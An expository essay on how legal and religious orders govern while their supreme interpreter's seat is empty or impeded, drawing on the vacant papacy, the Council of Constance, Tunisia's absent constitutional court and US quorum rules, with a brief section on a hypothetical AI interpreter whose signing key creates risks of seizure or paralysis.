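# Governing between the removal of a supreme interpreter and the seating of a successor

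## What an empty interpreter's seat puts at risk

Most legal orders rest on a founding text, such as a constitution, a treaty or a body of religious law, and people disagree about what the text means. Many orders settle these disagreements through a supreme interpreter, a person, body or machine whose reading of the text binds everyone and cannot be appealed. In the Catholic Church the supreme interpreter is the pope, and the *Code of Canon Law* allows no appeal against his sentences or decrees. In the United States it is the Supreme Court, nine judges whose reading of the Constitution no other court can overturn.

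Popes die, and judges die, resign, fall ill and sometimes lose their posts. Until a successor takes office, the legal or religious order has to run without anyone who can make a final ruling on what its text means.

### Vacancy, impediment and suspension

The interpreter's office is vacant when no one lawfully holds it, and impeded when the holder keeps it but cannot exercise it. Church law distinguishes the two and provides for a papal see that is "vacant or entirely impeded", although Viana (2013), written after Benedict XVI resigned, notes that nobody had yet applied the provisions for an impeded see. Under the Vatican's code, an ordinary bishop's see is impeded only if captivity, banishment, exile or incapacity clearly prevents him from doing his work, to the point where he cannot reach his people even by letter. Outsiders can check most of this fairly strict test without a doctor or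 a theologian.

A suspended interpreter may be healthy, free and eager to rule, and may insist that the suspension is unlawful. Unlike an illness, a suspension lasts until the body that ordered it decides to lift it, so that body controls the length of the gap. Suspending a supreme interpreter raises a further problem, because the clauses on suspension are part of the text that he or she has final authority to interpret.

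These distinctions matter in practice because a legal order can usually fill an empty seat but often cannot replace someone who still holds a seat and is unable to serve. Moss and Siskel (2004), in *The Least Vulnerable Branch*, asked what would happen to the US Supreme Court after a mass attack on Washington. The President and the Senate can replace justices who die, but nobody can replace a justice who is alive and incapacitated. The Court needs a quorum of six justices to act validly, so it could not act with four in hospital, and neither the President nor Congress could restart it.

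In a milder case, the Court cancelled its whole term in 1811 because it could not reach its quorum of four. It had seven seats, but Justice Cushing had died, Justice Chase was too ill to attend, and two other justices did not get back to Washington in time from hearing cases around the country. Only one of the four absences was a vacancy, but people waiting for a judgment were no better off than if the whole bench had been empty.

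### Why an interpreter is harder to replace than a minister

When the head of a US government agency leaves, the President can usually appoint an acting official under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, and the agency carries on. Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, contrast this with agencies run jointly by a group of commissioners, whose seats acting officials may not fill, with few exceptions. Fifteen commissions went without a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025.

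One of the fifteen was the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. It lost its quorum in March 2025, after one member retired and President Trump removed another. The remaining member could not decide cases, while the administration kept removing thousands of federal employees. The board had already spent 2017 to 2022 without a quorum, and a federal appeals court still refused to let employees skip it and sue directly, because it considered the gap a "temporary circumstance". The board is not a supreme interpreter, since courts review its decisions, but every adjudicator shares its problem. A new programme can often wait for the next minister, but a court cannot control when people lose their jobs, so disputes keep coming during a vacancy.

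An interpreter's answers also outlast the case. If an acting minister adopts a bad policy, the next minister can drop it. But a ruling on what the founding text means may govern every later case of the same kind, and people sign contracts and plan their lives around it. US law therefore limits the effect of an emergency decision. If the Supreme Court lacks a quorum and most of the remaining justices conclude that it will not be able to hear a case by the next term, they affirm the lower court's judgment without setting a precedent. As Moss and Siskel point out, regional appeals courts can then read the same clause in opposite ways with nobody to choose between them, and a losing party may try again in another region. An order without its interpreter must either let a temporary one shape permanent law or accept inconsistent law for a while.

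The most distinctive difficulty is settling disputes about the vacancy itself. When people dispute an acting minister's right to the post, they go to court. The Congressional Research Service cites an 1898 Supreme Court decision that approved some acting service "under special and temporary conditions", and lists open questions about the modern statute, which courts can still decide. But if the dispute is over who may stand in for the supreme interpreter, or whether the seat is empty at all, the missing interpreter is the judge who would normally decide it. Brookings' *Preface* to a report on the continuity of US government describes a hypothetical attack that leaves rival claimants to the presidency and also kills the whole Supreme Court, so that there is "no final tribunal to appeal to".

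These risks are easy to overstate. In 1802 Congress cancelled two of the Supreme Court's terms, and the Court did not meet for fourteen months. *Marbury v. Madison*, now its most famous case, had to wait. Moss and Siskel found no evidence that this gap or the one in 1811 caused a constitutional crisis or made one worse. Lower courts kept working, and even in wartime big cases have often taken years to reach the Supreme Court. They worry about the few questions that cannot wait. The Court heard the challenge to President Truman's seizure of the steel mills just over a month after his order, and it decided whether newspapers could print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, about two weeks after the government first went to court to stop them. This evidence suggests that the danger of a vacancy depends less on its length than on whether an urgent case arises during it.

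### Paralysis and seizure

An order without its interpreter can fail through paralysis, when nobody has the power to decide, cases pile up and rights go unenforced. It can also fail through seizure, when someone uses the vacancy to gain lasting control by usurping the interpreter's powers, prolonging the vacancy or choosing the successor. People who write vacancy rules generally have one of these failures in mind, and a safeguard against one can make the other more likely.

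In an invented port city, the charter makes a single Arbiter the final judge of what it means. Because the founders feared a usurper, they barred anyone from issuing a binding reading while the seat is empty and required the council to choose each new Arbiter by a three-quarters vote. When the Arbiter dies, the harbourmaster doubles the tolls. It is unclear whether the charter allows this, and no one can rule on it. His friends hold just over a quarter of the council and vote down every candidate. Two years later the tolls are paying for his private guard. The founders' rules kept a usurper out of the Arbiter's seat, but they also let the harbourmaster's friends keep it empty while he gained power.

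If they had instead given the Arbiter's deputy full powers from the first day, the deputy would have decided the tolls case within a week. But the deputy would also have had a strong reason to keep the seat empty, and the power to issue a binding ruling on how long a deputy may serve.

Tunisia went through something close to the first version. Its 2014 constitution provided for a Constitutional Court. Parliament had to elect four of the judges by a two-thirds vote, which makes it hard for one party to pack a court, and the President and a judicial council were to name four each. As Human Rights Watch recounted in *In Tunisia, President’s Power Grab and an Absent Constitutional Court* (2021), parliament's deadline was 2015. Six years later, only one candidate had won enough votes, which also held up the other appointments, and the Court did not exist.

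On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied invoked Article 80, the constitution's emergency clause, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Reuters, in *Tunisian lawyers, politicians split on constitutional crisis* (2021), reported the next day that the legality of these steps depended on rival readings of the article, which the Constitutional Court was supposed to resolve but which it could not, because it had never been set up. Article 80 kept parliament in continuous session during an emergency and barred the president from dissolving it, but left unclear whether he could suspend it. After thirty days parliament could ask the court whether the emergency still existed, but by then parliament was suspended and there was still no court, and Saied extended the measures until further notice. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) concluded that he had taken advantage of the court's absence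 to read the article broadly.

He had also helped prolong the court's absence. Earlier that year, according to Human Rights Watch, he rejected bills that would have lowered the two-thirds threshold, arguing that the country was already in breach of the constitution on the court because the 2015 deadline had long passed. A working court might not have stopped him, but he would at least have had to defy a ruling rather than rely only on his own interpretation.

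Filling the seat quickly also carries a risk. Moss and Siskel see the conflict between restoring a court quickly and preserving its legitimacy as the central difficulty. If one president hurriedly appoints most of the judges, perhaps without the Senate's consent, the public may see the new court as a tool of the executive just when the public most needs a check on the executive. Moss and Siskel were reluctant to design rules that assumed politicians would act in bad faith, and expected them to act responsibly. That expectation is reasonable after a terrorist attack, but much weaker where the person who gains from the vacancy can also prolong it, as in Tunisia.

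### A legal order that runs on software

The same questions would arise in a machine-administered legal order, in which software applies the rules to cases and an AI system settles what the founding text means. Suppose a town's charter promises housing support to "every household in need". Ordinary software compares each applicant's income with a fixed threshold and pays or refuses, which needs no judgement because the rule is already settled. Then two sisters who share a flat for half of each year apply, and no rule covers them. The software passes the question to the AI interpreter, which reads the charter and decides whether the sisters are one household or two. Its ruling becomes a new rule for everyone in their position.

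The AI interpreter puts the ruling into effect by signing it with a cryptographic key, a secret number. The software checks each signature and rejects any new rule that lacks a valid one.

After the AI interpreter is removed, the software keeps paying settled claims according to the last readings it received, so for most residents nothing seems to have changed. New questions go into a queue. The key still works for anyone who has a copy. A human usurper has to persuade clerks and police officers to obey, and some may refuse, but the software accepts a valid signature from anyone. If the town's officials destroy the key to prevent its misuse and can't issue another, no later ruling can take effect, even one from a lawful successor. Seizure and paralysis can therefore both depend on the custody of a single key. The same risks apply to any stand-in interpreter, meaning a model, a panel of models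 or a group of people that answers urgent questions of meaning while the AI interpreter's office is vacant.

No such order exists yet. The closest existing documents are what *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) calls AI constitutions. These are long texts in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out the values and behaviour they want from their models, and which they use in training. They shape models and do not govern citizens, and no independent outside body settles disagreements about what they mean.

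The fuller idea, an AI that interprets an institution's founding purpose, has so far only been argued to be feasible. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that, once AI can do everything a human can, an institution could preserve AI minds that understand its purpose in detail and consult them whenever a new situation arises. It could guard against gradual changes in their values by starting fresh copies from the original state, briefing them in different ways and having them discuss the right answer, or by taking a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. The paper mostly doesn't address how likely anyone is to build this.

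### Six questions for any vacancy

Legal orders as different as a church and a trade treaty can be compared by asking the same things of each.

1. **When does the vacancy begin, and who declares it?** A death leaves little to argue about. With an illness or a contested removal, whoever makes the declaration opens the gap, and that power is worth capturing.

2. **Who acts?** The interim authority is whoever exercises some or all of the interpreter's powers until a successor takes office. A Catholic bishop has to draw up a list, soon after he arrives, of the people who would govern if he were impeded and there were no coadjutor, a bishop with the right to succeed him. The Vatican's code requires him to renew it at least every three years, and his chancellor keeps it secret. He thus chooses the names before anyone knows whom an emergency would favour. Some orders try to avoid the question with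 a holdover, a rule that keeps an outgoing official in place until the successor arrives. The US employment board had a version limited to one year. The member whose term ended in 2025 retired anyway, and a holdover is no help against removal.

3. **What is reserved?** A reserved matter is a decision that the interim authority may not take, because the order keeps it for the successor. The list can be short, or it can cover nearly everything, as in the papal rule that nothing be altered.

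4. **Who settles disputes about the interim rules?** A diocese can turn to Rome. When President Trump had removed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration, Bednar and Phillips report, the agency issued its own reading of its statute, under which a single member made a quorum. Courts stand above that agency. Nobody stands above a supreme interpreter, so an interim authority may end up as judge of its own powers.

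5. **What forces the vacancy to end?** Tunisia had a deadline, and nothing happened when parliament missed it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission normally needs three members, but if vacancies reduce it to two, those two count as a quorum for six months only. That puts a clock on the interim authority. It does not oblige a president to nominate anyone.

6. **What becomes of interim acts?** They can stand permanently or fall with the person who made them. An order can also treat them as provisional rulings, which bind during the vacancy and lapse unless the successor makes them permanent, an act known as confirmation. A successor is free to refuse, in principle, though that gets harder the longer people have been relying on the ruling.

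## The vacant papacy and the rule that nothing be altered

When a pope dies, the Catholic Church loses its supreme interpreter, its lawmaker and its highest judge at once. Under canon 335 of its code, nobody may alter anything in the government of the universal Church while the Roman see is vacant or entirely impeded, and everyone must follow the special laws made for these situations.

*Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996), which later popes have amended, is the special law for a vacancy. It entrusts the Church to the College of Cardinals, whose members under eighty also elect the next pope. Choosing the successor is one of the ways an interim authority can seize power, and much of the law serves to keep the cardinals from gaining anything by that choice.

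### What the cardinals may decide

Under no. 1 of the constitution, the College has no share in the powers that belonged to the pope. Any attempt to use them is void from the start and does not bind the next pope. Under no. 4, the cardinals cannot correct papal laws, add to them or grant a dispensation (an exception for a particular case), and John Paul II singled out the election rules for special protection. No. 3 also bars the cardinals from giving up any right of the Holy See, even to settle a dispute.

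The cardinals may handle only ordinary business, matters that cannot wait, and preparations for the election. They can pay to repair a collapsed roof, for example, but a disagreement over doctrine between two groups of bishops has to wait for the next pope.

No. 6 lets a majority of the assembled cardinals decide what counts as urgent, and no. 5 lets a majority of those present settle any doubtful or disputed point in the constitution itself. The cardinals therefore judge the limits of their own interim authority. John Paul II probably had little choice, because a dispute over who may vote for the next pope has to be settled before he is elected. As a limit on this power, no. 2 bars the cardinals from acting on matters that belong to the pope alone and from changing the election rules, even in urgent cases.

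Before the election starts, all the cardinals, including those too old to vote, meet daily in the General Congregation. A smaller Particular Congregation, made up of the Camerlengo, who looks after the Holy See's property during a vacancy, and three other cardinals who assist him, handles minor questions. Under no. 7 the cardinals draw the assistants by lot, one from each of the College's three ranks, and replace them after three days. The lottery and short terms make it hard for a small group to entrench itself. Only the General Congregation can reverse an earlier trio's decisions; a later trio cannot, so nobody gains by waiting for friendlier assistants.

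Pope Francis weakened the lottery in *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), which reorganised the Curia, the Church's central administration. One of the three assistants is now always the cardinal who coordinates the Council for the Economy, which supervises the Vatican's finances. In 2025 this was Reinhard Marx of Munich, according to Catholic Review, an American church newspaper. The Camerlengo gains a colleague who knows the accounts, but that seat no longer rotates, and its occupant owes his position to the late pope. The same reform abolished the Apostolic Camera, which the Camerlengo used to head and which dated from the twelfth century, according to Catholic News Agency. The Camerlengo can still demand financial reports from every Vatican administration.

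### Closing the pope's office

The Camerlengo certifies the death and seals the pope's study and bedroom. At one of their first meetings, the cardinals arrange to have the Fisherman's Ring and the lead seal used on papal letters destroyed, as no. 13 requires. This makes it harder to forge a letter and date it to the last week of the pope's life.

The Church can safely destroy these objects because a new pope receives new ones. His authority comes from his election, and the ring is only a sign of it. The town in the earlier example would need a similar way to give its next interpreter a new key.

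Under John Paul II's no. 14, the heads and members of the departments lose their posts when the pope dies, a rule Francis kept in 2022. The Camerlengo stays in office, as do the Major Penitentiary, who deals with private matters of conscience, the Almoner, who distributes the pope's charity, and the papal ambassadors. The departments stay open under their secretaries, the second-ranking officials, who may handle only ordinary business and need the new pope's confirmation within three months of his election. Even a general council of the world's bishops has to stop its work.

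This is nearly the opposite of a holdover. The late pope's most powerful appointees lose their posts just as the contest to succeed him begins, while the people who know the files keep working.

### Provisional decisions and permanent courts

Under No. 25, officials may grant minor favours requested of their department during the vacancy. Serious or disputed matters are reserved to the next pope if they can wait. If they cannot, the College may pass them to the cardinal who ran the department until the pope's death and the other cardinals who belonged to it, since the pope would probably have consulted them. Their decision is provisional and holds until the election.

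John Paul II's own example, a dispensation for someone who is dying, is a good case of urgency, but it also shows a weakness in provisional rulings. Once the dying person has relied on the dispensation, the next pope can't reverse its effect.

The rule for Vatican City, the state that the pope also governs, is stricter. Under no. 23 the cardinals may issue decrees only in urgent need, and these lapse at the end of the vacancy unless the new pope confirms them, so a decree cannot become permanent because he overlooks it. *Legge Fondamentale dello Stato della Città del Vaticano* (Leo XIV, 2026), the state's new basic law, contains the same rule.

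Under No. 26, two Vatican courts continue almost as normal during a vacancy, following their own laws: the Roman Rota, which mainly hears appeals, and the Apostolic Signatura, the highest tribunal below the pope. Even when there is a pope, their judgments do not ordinarily need his approval, as the Holy See confirmed in 2022 for cases within their competence. The Church separates deciding individual cases from laying down the law for everybody, and only the lawmaking stops during a vacancy. That separation is probably the most useful idea in the system. It allows a couple waiting for a ruling on their marriage to get one while there is no pope.

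### A deadline for starting the election

The 1996 version of no. 37 required the cardinals to wait fifteen full days for absent colleagues before starting the conclave, the closed meeting that elects the pope. They could wait a few more days for serious reasons, but those present had to begin once twenty days had passed. In *Normas Nonnullas*, Benedict XVI (2013) allowed an earlier start if every elector has arrived and kept the twenty-day limit.

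He made this change days before his own resignation took effect. Soon afterwards, Canon Law Made Easy's *When Will the Conclave Start?* (2013) told a reader that nobody could alter the new rules, because there was no pope. Even the whole College could not change a text that he had been free to rewrite a week or so earlier.

Absent cardinals cannot block the election. Whoever is present must begin it, and under no. 40 the others continue without a cardinal who refuses to come or leaves without good reason. Electing a pope requires only two thirds of the electors who are present and voting. A fixed quorum, like the one that prevented the US Supreme Court from holding its 1811 term, would let absentees stop the election.

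The law sets no deadline for the election. A long deadlock leads to a run-off between the two leading candidates, who may not vote in it, but the winner still needs two thirds. Benedict had insisted since 2007 that this threshold should never drop. In principle, a third of the cardinals could hold out for months, much as Tunisian politicians held out over their constitutional court. In practice, the cardinals are under more pressure to agree than Tunisia's deputies, who could miss a deadline and go home. The electors are shut inside the Vatican with little else to do, and may not write or telephone out except in proven emergencies.

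### Seventeen days in 2025

Francis died at 7.35 a.m. on 21 April 2025. According to the Holy See's *Apostolica Sedes Vacans* (2025), the Camerlengo, Cardinal Kevin Farrell, announced the death at 9.47, and officials formally certified it the same day. The funeral took place on 26 April, the fifth day after the death, within the four to six days the constitution allows. Nine days of mourning rites ran until 4 May.

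The conclave opened on 7 May, once fifteen full days had passed since the day of the death. This was the earliest date available without Benedict's shortcut, which requires every elector to be in Rome. America (2025), a Jesuit magazine, reported that only 124 electors were among the more than 180 cardinals who attended the General Congregation on 30 April. The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May, ending a vacancy of seventeen days.

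The meeting of 30 April was fairly typical of ordinary business. Five cardinals reported on the Holy See's finances, among them Marx, the assistant who sits by right, and Farrell. Fourteen others spoke about the needs of the Church, including polarisation and the shortage of vocations. These reports and speeches bound no one, but the cardinals also published a declaration on two procedural questions, in which they came much closer to exercising a pope's powers.

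### Did the cardinals interpret the limit or change it?

No. 33 sets the maximum number of electors at 120. Francis had appointed so many cardinals that 135 were eligible, and 133 were due to vote after two withdrew because of illness. According to figures from Radio Veritas Asia (2025), the number of eligible electors had exceeded 120 at each of the six consistories, the ceremonies at which a pope creates cardinals, that he held between June 2018 and December 2024. But 2025 was the first time more than 120 would take part in an election.

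Porto's *Cardinals explain why conclave will be legitimate and valid* reports that some commentators concluded the election might be invalid because Francis had exceeded the limit without first amending the rule. The cardinals answered in the Holy See's *Declaration of the Congregation of Cardinals* (2025) that Francis had used his supreme power to dispense with the limit by creating more than 120 cardinals. They said the additional cardinals had therefore acquired the right to vote under no. 36 when he created and published them.

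On one reading this was interpretation, which no. 5 plainly allowed, because the constitution's provisions conflict. It caps the electors at 120, but no. 36 gives the vote to every cardinal whom a pope has created and published, and no. 35 forbids excluding an elector for any reason. If 133 electors arrive, the text gives no way to choose which thirteen must leave. The cardinals also described a dispensation that a pope had already granted by his conduct while alive, rather than claiming to grant one themselves, which no. 4 forbids. That pope had exceeded his own limit six times in public, presumably knowingly.

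The critics also have textual arguments. The number 120 is not doubtful, and no. 5 covers only doubtful or disputed points. No. 36 grants the vote "in accordance with the norm of No. 33", which sets the limit of 120, although the reference may only be to the age limit in the same rule. Popes have also changed the election rules explicitly. Benedict did so in writing shortly before he left office, and Francis himself rewrote the rule on the Camerlengo's assistants without changing the limit. If cardinals can infer an unwritten dispensation from a dead pope's behaviour, they could treat many of his departures from the rules as changes to them, and the power to interpret would become a power to amend. Some of the cardinals deciding the question were also deciding whether they themselves could vote.

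The first reading seems stronger, mainly because enforcing the limit would have changed the election law far more openly than admitting everyone did. The College would have had to invent a test for excluding electors, such as seniority or a lottery. It also helped that the cardinals published their answer a week before the first ballot, when nobody could know which candidate it would favour.

The interim authority's decision about who may vote is effectively final, because the next pope cannot cure a mistake in it by confirming it. He can approve an interim decree about Vatican City because his authority does not depend on that decree. But if the thirteen extra voters had made the election invalid, the man elected would not have been pope, and his approval would have had no effect.

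The second question concerned Cardinal Angelo Becciu. He had given up the rights of a cardinal in 2020, after Francis asked him to resign, and in 2023 a Vatican court convicted him of embezzlement. He was appealing, and at first he said he would try to take part in the conclave. The rules do not clearly settle his case. No. 36 denies the vote to cardinals whom the Church has deposed, or who have renounced the cardinalate with the pope's consent, and the College cannot readmit them during a vacancy. Becciu could argue that he had given up his rights but was still a cardinal, and that no. 35 forbade his exclusion.

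The College never ruled on whether Becciu could vote. He announced that he would stay away, and the declaration only thanked him and expressed the hope that the courts would establish the facts. A ruling either way would have invited a challenge to the result, so his withdrawal spared the cardinals a difficult decision. They could not avoid the limit of 120 electors in the same way, because thirteen of them would not have volunteered to withdraw.

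### Vacant dioceses

Canon 428 of the Vatican's code applies the same maxim to a diocese that has lost its bishop, forbidding any alteration while the see is vacant. But the diocesan administrator, who heads the diocese temporarily, has much more power than the cardinals have in Rome. Canon 427 gives him the powers of a bishop, except those that the law or the nature of the matter excludes.

The Church can risk this because the Holy See can remove the diocesan administrator under canon 430. His role ends when the new bishop takes possession of the diocese. A group of priests called the college of consultors must elect him within eight days of hearing about the vacancy. If they fail, the metropolitan, the archbishop who heads the province, chooses him instead. Tunisia's deadline for electing judges had no such fallback.

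Canon 425 requires the administrator to be a priest of at least thirty-five who has not already been elected, appointed or presented as bishop of the same diocese. The acts of an administrator chosen in breach of these conditions are void. The last condition stops a designated successor from taking over before he has formally received the office. An administrator can still become a candidate later, so he may govern with his own promotion in mind. The administrator cannot also be the diocese's finance officer.

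Canon 428 also bars him, and everyone else, from removing, destroying or changing any document in the diocesan offices. An administrator might, for example, find a file of complaints against a friend. He has no power to make permanent policy, but he could permanently limit what the next bishop knows by burning the file. Unlike a bad interim decree, which a later order can cancel, the loss of a record that nobody remembers cannot be reversed.

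Canon 1420 §5 protects the diocesan court during a vacancy. The judicial vicar, who heads the court, and his deputies remain in office, and the administrator cannot remove them, but they need the new bishop's confirmation when he arrives. The administrator therefore cannot replace a judge in the middle of a case, although a judge who wants to keep his post may still have reason to guess what the next bishop would like.

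Canon 417 covers the hours or days before anyone knows that the vacancy has begun. If a bishop dies abroad and his deputy signs a permit that afternoon, the permit is valid, because the deputy's acts keep their force until he receives definite news of the death. People who dealt with the deputy in good faith do not have to check whether the bishop was alive when he signed.

### A pope who is alive but cannot govern

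All of these papal rules apply to a vacancy. Canon 335 also mentions a Roman see that is entirely impeded and refers to special laws for that case, but no pope has issued any. If a pope fell into a long coma, *Universi Dominici Gregis* would not apply, and the College would have no power to govern or to hold an election.

The department heads would keep their posts, since they lose them only in a vacancy, and the courts would continue to hear cases. But under the 2022 reform most decisions of major importance need the pope's approval, and nobody could give it. Only a pope can appoint bishops or confirm those elected by others. As bishops died, their dioceses would pass to administrators who may alter nothing, and after some years much of the Church could be under rules designed for a gap of a few months.

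An ordinary diocese is better prepared than the papacy. The bishop keeps a secret list of replacements, and whoever takes over must inform the Holy See. If a church penalty prevents a bishop from acting, the metropolitan must refer the case to the Holy See immediately. These rules are hard to apply to the pope, who has no superior to inform.

Geraldina Boni, a canon lawyer at the University of Bologna, published a draft law for when a pope cannot govern in *Una proposta di legge, frutto della collaborazione della scienza canonistica* (Boni, 2021). She asked canonists around the world to improve it before they offered it to the Church's authorities. She distinguishes a temporary impediment, which may come from outside causes or from a passing physical or mental illness, from a permanent incapacity. In remarks that IHU (2025), an institute at a Jesuit university in Brazil, published in March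 2025 while Francis was in hospital, she argued that a temporary impediment needs rules for governing in the meantime. She argued that a permanent incapacity needs a procedure that leads to a vacancy and a conclave, since a permanently incapable pope cannot express the will to resign.

Other canonists have examined parts of the scheme. Oliosi (2023), in *Il regolamento per il funzionamento della consulta medica*, considered how a medical board would operate. Tomer, in *Dalla sede totalmente impedita alla sede vacante*, discussed the Camerlengo's role in the draft and after the 2022 reform. Ganarin (2023), in *Renuntiatio e sede romana prorsus impedita*, defended keeping an impeded see legally distinct from a resignation. The distinction matters because a resignation is the pope's own free act, and if officials could treat his silence as consent, they could retire a pope who was merely ill.

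The hardest part is finding that a pope will never recover. Under canon 1404, nobody may judge the pope. A doctor who recognises a fact is arguably not judging a person, any more than the Camerlengo is when he certifies a death. But "permanent" is a prediction, and doctors are sometimes wrong. If the pope woke up after a conclave had elected someone else, two men would have a claim to the papacy. The Church last settled that kind of conflict through the Council of Constance and a two-year vacancy. A medical board would at least separate the people who make the finding from the cardinals, who would gain the power to elect a new pope.

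Moving too slowly also does harm, as the coma example shows. A law could reduce that harm by giving someone limited powers while the pope is impeded, without declaring the see vacant. Only a pope can enact such a law, though, and he must do it while he is well. Once he is entirely impeded, canon 335 forbids everyone else to change the rules.

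## The Council of Constance and the papal vacancy of 1415 to 1417

In 1414 three men claimed to be pope. The Catholic Church had been split since 1378, when the cardinals who had elected Urban VI said they had voted under pressure and chose a rival. This produced one line of popes in Rome and another in Avignon. In 1409 a council at Pisa deposed both popes and elected a third, but neither of the deposed popes gave way.

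Another council met at Constance, in southern Germany, in November 1414. It removed all three claimants, and the Church had a single pope again in November 1417. The council was the interim authority, with far wider powers than the cardinals have today.

### How the see became vacant

John XXIII, the Pisan pope, had summoned the council with the support of Sigismund, the German king. On 2 March 1415 he offered to resign, but on 20 March he fled Constance at night in disguise. Within a week the council declared that his departure had not dissolved it. On 6 April, in the decree *Haec Sancta*, it claimed that its power came directly from Christ and that even a pope had to obey it in matters of faith, the schism and church reform. It suspended John on 14 May and deposed him on 29 May.

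Just before it deposed John XXIII, the Council of Constance ruled that if the papal see fell vacant, nobody could begin an election without the council's consent. The decrees, which Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Concilium Constantiense* reproduces in Norman Tanner's translation, make any election held without that consent void. Without this rule, John's cardinals could have elected a successor as soon as he was deposed. The council also barred all three papal claimants from re-election.

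Gregory XII, the Roman claimant, resigned through a representative on 4 July 1415. He did not recognise a council that John had summoned, so his envoys first summoned the assembled bishops again in Gregory's name. The council accepted this "insofar as it seems to pertain to him", reasoning that a precaution harms nobody. It also accepted his cardinals, let his officials keep their posts and ratified what he had lawfully done among his own followers.

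Benedict XIII, the Avignon claimant, refused to resign. The council deposed him on 26 July 1417 "as a precautionary measure", although it held that he had already lost any right to the papacy.

The precautions mattered because Catholics disagreed about when the vacancy had begun. It began on 29 May 1415 for those who thought John was the true pope, on 4 July for Gregory's followers, and only in July 1417 for Benedict's. The council did not need to choose between these views, because the see was empty under all three once Benedict was removed.

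### A council in the pope's place

The council kept the Curia, the pope's administration, running. In April 1415 it had forbidden John to move the Curia out of Constance and told its officials to keep working there. In August the council authorised judges to decide cases and to hear them in pairs. It issued bulls, or sealed official letters, in its own name, and anyone who forged one faced the same penalty as a forger of papal letters.

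The council also sent out the letters for bishops and other prelates whom John had appointed before his suspension, and for most of the favours he had granted. But it held back his "expectative" graces, which promised someone a church post before it fell vacant. The council probably saw less harm in disappointing the people who held these promises than in leaving a diocese without its bishop. The promises would also have used up posts that the next pope might want to fill.

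One of the council's cases was a dispute between Frederick, duke of Austria, and the bishop of Trent. The council warned the duke in November 1415, heard a report on the case in February 1417 and condemned him that March. It also issued an ordinance to settle quarrels between two branches of the Franciscans, and it reserved for itself the disputes in which men from rival sides of the schism held the same office.

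The council also issued final rulings on doctrine, which the modern rules reserve to the next pope. On 15 June 1415, about two weeks after deposing John, it forbade priests to give wine to lay people at communion. On 6 July it condemned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus as a heretic and handed him over to the secular authorities, who burned him. It condemned his follower Jerome of Prague in May 1416.

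### Waiting for Benedict's supporters

The council could have elected a pope in the summer of 1415, but Aragon, Castile and Navarre still recognised Benedict. An election without them risked repeating the mistake made at Pisa. Sigismund therefore left for Spain that July to persuade Benedict to resign. John Paul Adams writes in his history of the election (California State University, Northridge) that King Ferdinand of Aragon left his sickbed to join the effort. Benedict fled rather than meet the two kings.

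Benedict's supporters were more willing to negotiate than he was, but they could not simply answer a summons from a council they did not recognise. Under the Treaty of Narbonne, agreed on 13 December 1415, each side summoned the other to a council at Constance, and the united council would then deal with Benedict. The Spanish rulers renounced him soon afterwards, but their envoys were slow to join the council: Aragon's joined in October 1416, Navarre's in December and Castile's only in June 1417. The council deposed Benedict less than six weeks later.

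Benedict delayed the election by about two years, although he had hardly any followers by the end. The council was waiting for the kings who had supported him. The wait also prolonged the council's own rule, and no higher authority could have set a deadline. But the case against Benedict advanced as the Spanish envoys arrived, which suggests that the council was not delaying to stay in power.

### Reform first or a pope first

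With Benedict gone, the council had to decide whether to reform the papacy before filling it. Sigismund and the Germans, with English support for much of the time, wanted reform first. They hoped to limit the pope's income and his control of appointments, and a new pope would have good reason to protect both. The cardinals and most of the French, Italians and Spaniards wanted an election first. They could argue that the Church had gone without an agreed head for almost forty years and that a quarrel over reform might break up the new union.

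National rivalries made agreement harder. Mandell Creighton's chapter *The Council of Constance and the Election of Martin V* describes how near unanimity on ending the schism broke down once that goal was close. England and France were at war, and Sigismund had allied with Henry V of England in 1416. Robert Hallum, bishop of Salisbury and a leading English reformer, died in September 1417, and the English then moved towards the cardinals' position.

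Henry Beaufort, bishop of Winchester and uncle of Henry V, arrived in October, supposedly on his way to Jerusalem. Cardinal Guillaume Fillastre noted in his diary that few people began such a voyage in winter. He also recorded a rumour that Beaufort was helping to broker an agreement because he wanted to be elected pope.

The compromise was to pass some reforms at once, bind the next pope to deal with the rest, and then hold the election. The most important early reform was *Frequens*, passed on 9 October 1417. It required the next general council within five years, another seven years after that, and one every ten years from then on. A pope could bring a council forward but never postpone it. He had to name the place, with the council's consent, in the month before the current council ended. If he did not, the council would choose, so he could not prevent the next meeting by doing nothing.

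The council also made rules for any future schism. If two men claimed to be pope, a council would meet within a year, and the bishops would have to attend without waiting for a summons. Neither claimant could preside, and both would lose their governing powers from the day the council opened until it settled the dispute. If cardinals said they had elected someone out of fear, as they did in 1378, they could not elect anyone else until a council had examined the claim, unless the man they had chosen resigned or died.

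On 30 October the council listed eighteen further subjects that the new pope was bound to reform, together with the council, before it dissolved. They included his revenues, the number of cardinals and the grounds on which a pope could be corrected or deposed.

### An electorate for one occasion

At Constance the cardinals' titles were in doubt, because each had received his from one of the disputed popes. The cardinals were also unevenly divided among the nations. Of the 23 who eventually voted, 15 were Italian, 7 were French, 1 was Spanish, and none were English or German.

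The council already voted by "nations", large regional groups, rather than by individual, which had reduced the advantage of the many Italian bishops. In mid-October 1417 a committee began to negotiate a similar arrangement for electing the pope. The Italians and French proposed a simple ballot, but the Germans objected that they and the English would be outnumbered, and Fillastre objected that it could produce a pope for whom no cardinal had voted. The English offered to leave the election to the College of Cardinals if they and the Germans each received a vote in it, but the cardinals refused.

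On 22 October the French cardinal Pierre d'Ailly proposed separate majorities, and the council adopted a version of his plan. Each of the five nations (Italian, French, German, English and Spanish) would send six deputies to join the cardinals. A winner needed two thirds of the cardinals and two thirds of each nation's deputies, which meant at least sixteen cardinals and four deputies from each nation, or 36 of the 53 electors.

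Cardinal Adimari of Pisa objected that a few people could hold up the election. Three deputies from a single nation could block a candidate whom the other fifty electors supported. Fillastre complained that the cardinals were worse off, since it took eight of them to block a candidate.

The council accepted this risk because it wanted a pope whom nobody could later disown. The decree's stated aim was that "no doubts or scruples" should remain about the election. A king could hardly call the new pope a foreign imposition if at least four of the six deputies from the king's own nation had voted for the pope. The cardinals also expressly consented to the arrangement, which made it harder for them to repeat the complaint of 1378. The decree applied "for this time only", so they did not permanently lose the right to elect.

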